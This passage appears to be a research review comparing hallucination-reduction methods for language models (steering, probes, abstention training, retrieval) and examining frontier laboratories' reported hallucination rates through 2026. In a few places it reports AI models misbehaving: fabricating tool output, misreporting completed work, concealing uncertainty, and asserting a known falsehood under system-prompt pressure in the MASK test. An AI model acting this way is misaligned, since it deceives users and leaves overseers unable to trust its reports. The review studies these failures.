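Most studies of these fixes compare a new method with the unmodified model or with methods of the same kind, such as a new steering method with older ones. The few studies that test different kinds of fix on the same model and questions are therefore the best guide to which works better.

### Which fixes have met on the same questions

The most useful comparison of steering and fine-tuning involves a hybrid of the two. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sampled ten answers to each question. They classed the question as known if at least seven answers were right and as unknown if at least seven were wrong. They computed steering vectors from the two groups, much as Itai and colleagues did for abstention. They then trained part of one layer to produce the steered activations by itself, so that no vector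 had to be added each time the model ran.

Yang and colleagues measured how often the model gave wrong answers to unknown questions. With 640 training examples, CASAL did at least as well on this measure as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or GRPO did with 12,800. It refused 7.3% of known TriviaQA questions, compared with 10.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.8% after GRPO. On PopQA, however, CASAL reduced accuracy on known questions from 91.1% to 85.1%, while direct preference optimisation kept it at 90.3%. The test also leaves out questions the model gets right four to six times out of ten, for which it is probably hardest to decide whether to answer. Ordinary steering had a similar hallucination rate on unknown questions, but Yang and colleagues report that CASAL better preserved performance on known ones.

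Nguyen and colleagues tested both steering and probes in their study of the commit-abstain circuit. Their baselines included MERA, a steering method with calibrated abstention. Averaged over the ten models, MERA made the right decision about whether to answer in 60.7% of cases, compared with 79.2% for the HaMI probe and 69.2% for the models' own margin with no intervention.

Two studies compare probes with reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues found that their calibration reward ranked answers better than a probe did, but the probe was weak. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training for accuracy and then using a probe to withhold answers did slightly better than rewarding abstention.

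In the TruthRL experiments, Wei, Yang and colleagues also compared retrieval with abstention training by testing each with and without the other. With neither, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a net score of −38.7. Retrieval alone raised it to −7.9, TruthRL alone to 5.7, and the two together to 23.1. Retrieval mostly added correct answers and TruthRL mostly removed wrong ones, so the combination kept most of both gains.

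Retrieval and abstention training don't always combine well. In *DeclineCraft*, where every model had retrieved documents, Trust-Align 3B declined 395 answerable questions. The model it was trained from answered 43.2% of those correctly, compared with 49.1% of all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average.

A limited literature search found no study that compared steering or probes with retrieval on the same questions, and no controlled comparison of an interpretability-based fix with abstention training on long answers.

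### Results by type of question

The next table gives at least one result for each type of test. Figures are percentages of all questions unless a cell gives another unit, and each arrow points from the baseline result to the result with the fix. In the rows for unanswerable questions, "wrong" is the share of those questions that the model answered, and the last two columns refer to the answerable questions in the same test. A dash marks a missing figure. Many of the figures are calculated from published ones.

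| Questions | Fix | Model | Baseline | Wrong | Correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | Steering with backtracking | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Unsteered | 33.2 → 6.1 | – | 99.5 → 85.8 |
| | FineSteer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Unsteered | 54.5 → 37.7 | – | – |
| **Short:** SimpleQA | LoRA probe withholds answers | Llama-3.3-70B | No probe | 54.9 → 9.5 | 21.2 → 9.6 | 76.1 → 19.1 |
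| ParaRel, new topics | R-Tuning-R | LLaMA-13B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 → 7.2 | 41.8 → 23.0 | 100 → 30.2 |
| PopQA | I-CALM prompt | GPT-5 mini | Ordinary prompt | 51 → 20 | 46 → 36 | 97 → 56 |
| Four sets | TruthRL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 61.4 → 12.9 | 22.7 → 18.6 | 84.1 → 31.5 |
| Four sets | Retrieval | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 61.4 → 46.5 | 22.7 → 38.6 | 84.1 → 85.1 |
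| Four sets | Retrieval and TruthRL | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Prompt only | 61.4 → 14.6 | 22.7 → 37.6 | 84.1 → 52.2 |
| TriviaQA | Learned selector | Qwen3-14B | Calibrated confidence | 4.6 → 4.5 | 15.6 → 26.4 | 20.2 → 30.9 |
| **Long:** LongFact++ | Probes, training and repairs | Gemma-3-12B-IT | Original model | 17.5 → 7.4 claims per answer | 46.1 → 49.5 claims per answer | – |
| Open-ended prompts | Binary retrieval-augmented reward | Qwen3 | Original model | 39.3% fewer | – | – |
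| Biographies | Browsing | gpt-5-thinking | No browsing | 3.7 → 1.0% of claims | – | – |
| **Unanswerable:** three sets | Abstention components × 3 | Ten models, 3–14B | Unmodified | 29.6 → 19.7 | – | 68.0 → 58.5 |
| Three sets | Policy that reads the circuit | Ten models, 3–14B | Unmodified | 29.6 → 24.5 | – | 68.0 → 87.3 |
| *DeclineCraft* | Trust-Align 3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Original, with retrieval | 64.3 → 10.7 | 49.1 → 22.7 | 97.6 → 43.6 |

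Ranking the rows by how much they reduce wrong answers would be misleading, because the baselines differ. Among the fixes for short questions, R-Tuning-R has the largest reduction, at 88%, and the learned selector has the smallest, at 4%. But the selector's baseline had already withheld most of the wrong answers. When Terven and colleagues only put a confidence threshold in the prompt, the same Qwen3-14B answered 34.1% of the questions wrongly. Compared with that rate, the selector reduced wrong answers by 87%. It also gave more correct answers than its baseline, whereas R-Tuning-R lost nearly half of its baseline's correct answers.

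The choice of grader can change the result as much as the choice of baseline. Weng and colleagues found that Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's TruthfulQA score by 4.9 points when GPT-4 graded the answers, but by only 0.1 points with BLEURT, a model that compares an answer with reference answers. Exact matching, which accepts only the listed answers, can be even stricter. In Terven and colleagues' tests, a person working with labels suggested by ChatGPT reviewed 62 responses that exact matching had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample wasn't random, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

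The models also differ. LLaMA-13B had no training to follow instructions and always answered after ordinary fine-tuning, so there was a lot of guessing to reduce. GPT-5 mini already abstained readily when told it could. A method that removes 80% of one model's errors may remove a much smaller share of another's if the remaining errors are harder to recognise.

The ranking of two methods can change with the type of question. Semantic entropy was almost useless on Nguyen and colleagues' unanswerable questions, making the right decision in 54.9% of cases. On answerable trivia, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found it about as good as TruthRL at choosing which answers to withhold. Semantic entropy measures disagreement among sampled answers, which is a sensible way to detect a fact the model fails to recall but works poorly when every answer repeats the same false premise.

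### Why TruthfulQA is a weak common yardstick

Steering researchers have used TruthfulQA more than any other test, but it mostly tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Abstention training and retrieval are mainly meant for facts the model lacks. A fix could do well on one problem and fail on the other, so TruthfulQA alone is not enough to compare the methods.

TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so later models may have learned them in training. A high score could then reflect memorization and leave less room for any fix to help. Steering has a further advantage because ITI, for example, learns its directions from some TruthfulQA questions and is tested on others. A fair comparison would be with fine-tuning on the same questions, rather than with a general abstention method that has never seen them.

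Another problem is that the scoring counts evasion as truthful, as the backtracking results showed. With only 817 questions, a two-point difference is about 16 answers.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning, but it did not test hallucination. It tested whether each method could make two Gemma 2 models work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their responses to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent response that ignores the instruction scores zero.

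They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model and chose the best steering strength separately for every concept. The table averages the scores over the two layers.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning that learns small edits to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction trained on examples | 0.57 | 0.52 |
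| Difference between average activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, probably because larger models follow instructions better, while the results of most steering methods hardly changed. A comparison on a small model may therefore overstate how well steering performs relative to prompting.

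The probe was much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. It detected whether text contained a concept with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for prompting and 0.70 for sparse autoencoder features. Roy and colleagues found the same contrast for hallucination, where probes detected some wrong answers but steering corrected none.

These results are only suggestive for hallucination. A prompt can instruct a model to mention a bridge or to abstain when unsure, but it can't identify which of the model's beliefs are false. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features often miss abstract ideas, which may have lowered those features' scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all.

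Prompting sometimes does worse than steering. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge an argument's logic regardless of how believable its conclusion was. On English problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 98.3% with steering, 98.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 69.9% with a prompt to reason step by step. But strong steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions, because it suppressed the content of the text along with the bias. *RealControlBench* (2026), which also compares steering with prompting, found that gains on familiar reasoning problems did not consistently carry over to new ones.

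*TRACESTEER* (2026) compares steering with example prompts for reducing hallucination. It tests them on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time, so its results may not apply to ordinary models.

### Side effects across steering methods

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, compared five steering methods on hallucination itself, using Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. If *y* is the share of prompts without a hallucination before steering and *y*′ the share afterwards, they define a method's effectiveness on a dataset as

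(*y*′ − *y*) / (1 − *y*)

Raising the share from 60% to 70%, for instance, closes a quarter of the remaining gap. They also measured what they call entanglement, the change in all the other behaviours they tested:

√(mean of (*y*′ − *y*)²)

Here *y* and *y*′ are scores on the other behaviours. Because of the square, any change counts as a side effect, even an improvement.

None of the five methods worked reliably. On questions answered from memory, two improved Llama's accuracy by about 50% over its baseline, but steering barely helped Gemma or Qwen. On questions about supplied passages, a gated method cut Gemma's hallucinations by 54.5% when the passages contradicted themselves. But with the standard settings, four of the five methods made Gemma slightly worse on average across both kinds of hallucination.

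Siu and colleagues used two methods to steer Llama toward fewer errors when answering from memory. One also made the model more faithful to supplied passages, while the other made it less faithful. Steering against hallucination also shifted the political views the models expressed, by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Scores on reasoning tests barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the political shift.

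Siu and colleagues treat TruthfulQA as a test of misconceptions and measure hallucination with other datasets, including one from *HalluLens*. This makes their results more relevant to obscure facts than those of most steering studies. However, they compare steering methods only with each other and with the unsteered model. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) is similarly limited to steering, testing ITI and three other methods on several behaviours, including hallucination. Its multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would admit ignorance in its own words.

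### Learned policies against answer selection

A developer can teach the model when to answer or leave that decision to a separate component. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared these options in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* At a confidence threshold of *t*, a correct answer earned 1 − *t*, a wrong one lost *t*, and an abstention earned zero. They trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each, and tested it at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which it had not seen in training. The separate component was their learned selector, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers.

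The table gives averages over the two thresholds on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Reinforcement learning, lowest-scoring variant | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 |
| Reinforcement learning, highest-scoring variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Original model's calibrated confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
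| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 |
| Decline every question | 0% | – | 0 |

Another reinforcement learning variant answered 31.0% of the questions, almost the same share as the selector, but 25.7% of its answers were wrong, compared with 14.5% of the selector's. Even filtering answers by the original model's confidence, calibrated on 500 examples, gave a higher mean score than any of the trained policies. Part of the selector's lead over this confidence filter comes from the 85% threshold, where the filter released only two answers.

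The result is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it seems, partly because each policy trained on only 504 questions, while the selector used 2,000. The results also varied so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues could not establish which variant was best. TruthRL, which used a more flexible grader and different training settings, had much clearer gains.

Terven and colleagues also point out that the model learns about the threshold only when the responses sampled for a question include both answers and abstentions. If every response is an attempt to answer, raising *t* lowers all their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average reward cancels the change.

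The selector isn't a probe on the answering model's activations, so its success supports separating the two decisions more than it supports interpretability.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would start every method from the same model, ideally a recent one that already abstains when asked, train each on the same questions, and compare error rates at equal coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal coverage with one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so we can't tell from these figures which model is better at abstaining.

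A comparison at equal compute has to count labeling, the search for the best steering layer, and any extra computation at inference. A linear probe adds almost no computation per answer, whereas semantic entropy requires several answers to every question, and retrieval adds documents to the prompt. One baseline should be a prompt that permits abstention, since it sometimes achieves much of the same effect with almost no extra compute.

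The test questions should include topics and kinds of error that were absent from training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates hallucinations that draw on what a model associates with the subject from those that do not. A LLaMA model trained to refuse questions that produce hallucinations without these associations refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that produce hallucinations based on associations. Testing on only one kind would have overstated or understated how well the training worked.

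The test should also include combinations of methods, because the TruthRL results suggest that retrieval and abstention training have different effects. It also needs to be large, because reliably distinguishing an error rate of 15% from one of 17% would require roughly 5,000 answers from each method, or about 17,000 questions if each method answers 30% of them. Comparing the methods on identical questions would reduce that number, but 817 questions would still be few.

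### The closest existing study

Zhang, Wang and colleagues come closest to this design. They tested three open models on three sets of short factual questions, trained every method from the same starting model on the same data, and compared error rates at equal coverage. They also worked out where any advantage came from. If *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything and *c* is the coverage after the fix, the new error rate among answered questions is

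*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *G*ₐ − *G*_d × (1 − *c*)/*c*

*G*ₐ measures how much the fix improves the model's answers. It is the number of wrong answers the fix corrects minus the number of correct answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *G*_d measures how well the fix chooses which questions to decline. It is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

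For example, suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 400 answers, of which 320 are wrong. *G*_d is 80%, *G*ₐ is zero, and 180 of the 600 remaining answers are wrong, a rate of 30%. If training withholds wrong answers just as well but also corrects 30 more answers than it turns from right to wrong, *G*ₐ is 5% and the error rate falls to 25%.

This is close to what happened with TruthRL. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the untrained model at the same coverage, reached 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer errors than this filter because it answered better (its *G*ₐ averaged 5.1%), even though its reward was designed to teach abstention.

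Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model only for accuracy, using the two-valued reward that almost eliminated abstention in the TruthRL experiments. They then used a probe to withhold doubtful answers. This combination had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 lower than that of UCPO, another reinforcement learning method for abstention. Developers can also adjust its coverage at any time by moving the probe's threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

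The combination has a small lead over TruthRL, winning 17 of 27 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, one of two equally good methods would win at least that many about a quarter of the time. The combination's advantage over R-Tuning is more convincing. Accuracy training accounts for much of the success, since it lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons with filters on the untrained model.

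Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but a probe refitted to the trained model still selected answers nearly as well as before. This makes it more likely that Damani and colleagues' choice of probe partly explains why the calibration reward beat a probe by a large margin in their tests, although their questions came with documents.

The study does not test steering or retrieval, and it covers only short answers. The most useful extension would be to add retrieved documents to both TruthRL and the accuracy-trained model with its probe, then repeat the comparison on long answers, where a system has to judge each claim separately.

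## Hallucination rates reported by frontier laboratories

Researchers can run controlled comparisons of training and interpretability only on models they can retrain or probe. For their flagship models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead each publish comparisons of new models with their own earlier ones. They change their tests often, so the results can rarely be compared over time. AA-Omniscience, a test run outside these laboratories, comes closest to allowing such comparisons.

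### OpenAI from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a large drop in hallucinations for GPT-5 on prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. The three system cards it published between July and September 2026 use harder prompts and different baselines, as the table shows.

| Card | New model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Representative of ChatGPT use | Responses with a major factual error fell from 22.0% to 4.8% |
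| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Flagged by users | "Slightly fewer" factual errors |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, flagged by users, high-stakes | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged by users | "Substantially fewer" factual errors |

The July and August results for GPT-5.6 Sol are not directly comparable, because they cover different versions of Sol and use different baselines. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a slight improvement over GPT-5.5. The August card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reported a reduction of about 60% for an updated Sol compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. GPT-5.5 Instant is a weaker baseline, so it left more errors to remove. OpenAI ran the safety tests for the August card at the lowest reasoning settings, which most ChatGPT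 users get.

The August card describes the method in more detail. A grading model with web access looks for factual errors in each response, and OpenAI calculates the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. Sol's reduction was about the same on all three sets of prompts. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, reduced errors by more than 60% on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts but by only about 30% on the other two sets.

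For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the improvement is largest at very low reasoning settings. It is unclear which version of Sol was used for comparison. Two were in use by September, and OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first tested. The same improvement would mean less if Sol had been made weaker or faster since July, and more if it had been improved.

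### Conversations that users flagged

The test behind the Astra result uses ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removes identifying details and has the new model respond. OpenAI then reports how often the response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Astra did better than Sol on both measures.

These rates can't show how often models make errors in ordinary use, because the test includes only conversations in which some model already made an error, or a user thought it had. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, and both make errors in 40 of them. A test built from the old model's 100 failures will give the new model an error rate of 40%, four times its true rate of 10%. The new model will also appear to make 60% fewer errors than the old one,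 although the two are equally accurate.

OpenAI warns about the inflated rates but not about the bias in comparisons. The size of this bias depends on which models made the flagged errors, and OpenAI identifies them only as "prior models". If some of the conversations came from Sol, Astra had an advantage. The August results suggest that the bias doesn't fully explain the declines OpenAI reported, since Sol improved about as much on fact-heavy and high-stakes prompts, which OpenAI did not choose from earlier failures.

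The selection also makes some kinds of error harder to find, because users can report only the errors they notice. A wrong date in a familiar biography is more likely to enter the test than an invented detail about an obscure company, so the test may include few of the errors most likely to mislead people.

OpenAI's second method is closer to ordinary use. For the July card, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final response to each, and labelled the responses automatically. OpenAI forecast that Sol would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI plays down an increase in fabricated facts by noting that their overall rate is very low and that the model judging them is imprecise, so they seem to have become more common. When OpenAI checked the method against real GPT-5.5 traffic, its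 estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Together with the "slightly fewer" errors on flagged conversations, these results suggest that factual reliability changed little between GPT-5.5 and the July version of Sol.

### Anthropic's Claude models

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, in which a model invents something about its own situation, such as a tool it doesn't have or a file that nobody attached. Mythos Preview had the highest net score of any Claude model on three recall tests: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions.

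Anthropic takes these scores as a sign of better calibration, but a net score also rises when a model knows more. The card gives the results only in charts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary by hugobowne, reports that Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of 100Q-Hard correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. That leaves 27% wrong for Mythos Preview, which gives a hallucination rate of 68%, the share of the questions it did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer. On ECLeKTic, a set of obscure questions in 12 languages, the summary reports 12.1% wrong and 55.2% unsure, a rate of 18%. These readings may be wrong, because Anthropic's captions describe the charts as net scores. If they are right, the model's hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions asked.

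Anthropic tested for input hallucinations with 500 prompts that required a missing tool and 500 that referred to missing information. Earlier models often made up the output of a command they could not run. Mythos Preview usually said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. According to hugobowne's reading, it avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the missing-tool prompts, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6.

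That comparison has the same bias as the test on flagged conversations, because Anthropic chose prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairer baseline because Anthropic did not use it to choose the prompts. It avoided hallucinating on 61.8% of them. The failure rate is therefore about 60% lower than Haiku 4.5's, compared with about 80% lower than Opus 4.6's.

Mythos Preview improved less on questions with false premises. Anthropic asked models whether an invented concept exists, then asked how people typically apply it. A model fails if it rejects the concept in the first question but answers as if it were real in the second. hugobowne gives an honesty rate of 80.0% for Mythos Preview and 76.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's caption labels the measure a dishonesty rate, but this is probably a mistake, because the text describes Mythos Preview as the model most likely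 to push back. Anthropic made this test harder after the Opus 4.6 card and added translated questions to ECLeKTic, so the results on both tests are not directly comparable with those published earlier.

Hallucination did not decline steadily in later Claude models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, led AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. The same publisher's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5, released in July, as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5.

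Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share weights but have different safeguards. On AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. It did significantly better than earlier models on input hallucinations in an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations. It did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. For example, Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt asked it to, although its reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false.

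Anthropic reported a net AA-Omniscience score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions, much higher than the 43 that Fable 5.1 scored on the full set that month on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. The gap may be partly because Fable 5.1's safeguards pass some questions to a weaker model. Differences in prompting or grading could also contribute.

Another possibility is that the model had seen the public questions in training. Artificial Analysis (2025) published all 600 of them in November 2025, and Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026. At the 2025 launch, models performed about equally well on the public questions and the full set, so a 14-point gap needs explaining. Artificial Analysis again found almost no average difference between public and private questions when it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, but that version has new public questions, which the models tested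 at launch had probably not seen in training. This result therefore doesn't rule out contamination of the old public questions.

### AA-Omniscience from 2025 to 2026

Gemini 3 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's own FACTS tests. On AA-Omniscience it was also more accurate, but it was just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it had the best accuracy and net score of 40 models in November 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

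The table shows results on the benchmark over the next year. The November 2025 figures come from The Decoder, the April 2026 figures from Jackson and colleagues, and the September figures from a later edition of their leaderboard. The final three rows come from Artificial Analysis. Correct and wrong answers are given as percentages of all questions.

| Version and date | Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
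|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| v1, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ≤ 56% | ≤ 23% | ≤ 52% | 33 |
| v1, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | ≤ 65% | ≤ 21% | ≤ 60% | 44 |
| v1.1, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
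| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | ≤ 48% | 2–4% | 4% | ≤ 46 |

Many of these figures are calculated from others. For example, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, so it got 37% of all questions wrong, which is 86% of the 43% it did not answer correctly. The limits marked "≤" come from the published top-three lists. For instance, GPT-6 Astra was not among the three most accurate entries in September, and the third had 65%, so Astra's accuracy was at most 65%. All of these figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

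Google's models had the largest decline, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The two figures are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy and added new ones. Dropping easy questions should affect the hallucination rate less than it affects accuracy, but the new questions could raise or lower the rate.

Claude Fable 5.1 appears in both versions, so it provides a rough check on the effect of the version change. Its hallucination rate was about 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one, and rounding could account for most of that difference. The effect may vary between models, but it would have to be far larger for Google's models to explain their fall from 88% to 4%. Much of the improvement also came before the version change. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrong answers fell from 41% of all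 questions to at most 23%, with little or no gain in accuracy, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have declined many questions that its predecessor would have guessed at.

The outside figures also support OpenAI's claim of progress with Astra, though only relative to GPT-5.5. Wrong answers fell from 37% of all questions with GPT-5.5 to at most 21% with Astra. Artificial Analysis changed its grading model between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference.

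### Knowing more and guessing more

At each date, the most accurate model did not have the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy in April but got 37% of all questions wrong, at least 14 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was almost as accurate. The newsletter writer karozieminski quotes the same 86% hallucination rate for GPT-5.5 and adds that, in OpenAI's own tests, its individual claims were right more often than an earlier model's. Both results can be true, because a model can make fewer errors on the facts that ChatGPT users usually ask about and still guess whenever it doesn't know the answer to a difficult exam question.

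Anthropic's models show how misleading the hallucination rate can be as a measure of progress. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the rate rose from 49% to 73%, even though correct answers rose from 36% to 67% of all questions and wrong answers fell from 31% to 24%. The rate rose because the newer model guesses on a larger share of the questions it can't answer correctly. Wrong answers still fell because there are only about half as many of those questions.

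Some models instead lower their hallucination rate mainly by answering fewer questions. In November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64%. By April 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 17%, but it was not among the top three for net score. This implies that it answered no more than about 32% of the questions correctly, fewer than Grok 4. In August, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model this small can answer very few of the questions correctly, so it presumably abstained on nearly all of them.

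Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate is somewhat similar. Argon's net score was not in the top three in November, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. It therefore abstained on, or only partially answered, at least about half of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has nearly three times the hallucination rate, but it gave at least 10 percentage points more correct answers and at most 3 points more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only for users who consider a wrong answer roughly four or more times as bad as a right one is good.

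The choice between Carbon and Fable 5.1 depends on the same judgement. Fable 5.1 answered about 9 percentage points more of the questions correctly, but also 17 points more incorrectly. It is the better model only for someone who considers the harm of a wrong answer to be less than about half the benefit of a right one, for example because they check every answer anyway.

### What the laboratories name as causes

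OpenAI gave its most specific explanation for GPT-5, but only for one kind of failure. OpenAI says the model is more honest about broken tools because training rewarded it for admitting that they were broken.

OpenAI does not give a cause for the fall in factual errors in either GPT-5.6 card, although it observes that larger models tend to do better on factuality. It also does not name a technique behind the improvement it reports in the hallucination section of the Astra card. Elsewhere in that card, OpenAI credits Astra's resistance to jailbreaks to new training techniques and describes changes that improved the model's alignment, ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of responses in reinforcement learning. Some of these changes may also have reduced hallucination, but OpenAI does not claim that they did.

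In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls reducing hallucinations and improving honesty "a core training objective for Claude", but does not describe the training data, the reward or how much each contributed. It gives no cause for the drop in input hallucinations in Mythos 5.1. The card's account of training mentions only post-training and fine-tuning towards the values in Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave.

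The available explanation for the results of Google's models comes from outside the company and addresses only their accuracy. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis took Gemini 3 Pro's high accuracy as evidence that the model is very large, because accuracy on the benchmark rises strongly with size. The hallucination rate does not follow size in this way, so size alone is a poor explanation for the later fall from 88% to 4%. Artificial Analysis reports Argon's rate without suggesting a cause.

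When OpenAI and Anthropic explain their reported hallucination rates, they attribute them to training. Both companies use tools that read activations in their flagship models, but for other purposes. For example, OpenAI runs GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that monitor its activations for unsafe content in sensitive domains, not false claims. Like Obeso and colleagues' probes, these classifiers can stop an answer partway.

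## Why the reported declines are credited to training

People usually credit training when a new model hallucinates less than its predecessor. In a broad sense this is nearly always right, because the two models differ mainly in their weights, which training sets. But "training" can refer to a larger model, better pretraining text, a new reward for admitting ignorance, or even a reward computed by an interpretability probe. A laboratory could therefore truthfully credit training for a decline that interpretability helped cause.

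### What the laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI says a reward made GPT-5 more honest about broken tools, and Anthropic calls reducing hallucination a training objective for Claude but doesn't describe the method. Neither statement rules out the use of probes or steering. The closest thing to inside evidence comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he writes that he would be very surprised if laboratories used model internals to train frontier models in the near future, because they would have to change highly optimised software.

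One reader replied that the change would take a few days at most. Nanda agreed that scoring finished answers with a probe would be easier than he had implied, but he still expected laboratories to want a significant gain before adding anything to such an expensive process. He was making an informed guess as someone at one company, not disclosing what any laboratory does.

Outsiders mostly infer the cause of the reported declines from published experiments. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training reduced hallucination, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or direct preference optimisation. These studies show that training can reduce hallucination, but not that it caused any particular reported decline.

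Newer models don't always hallucinate less, either. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but reports that Claude Opus 5 hallucinates facts slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall. An outsider would need to know how the two models' training differed to explain both results.

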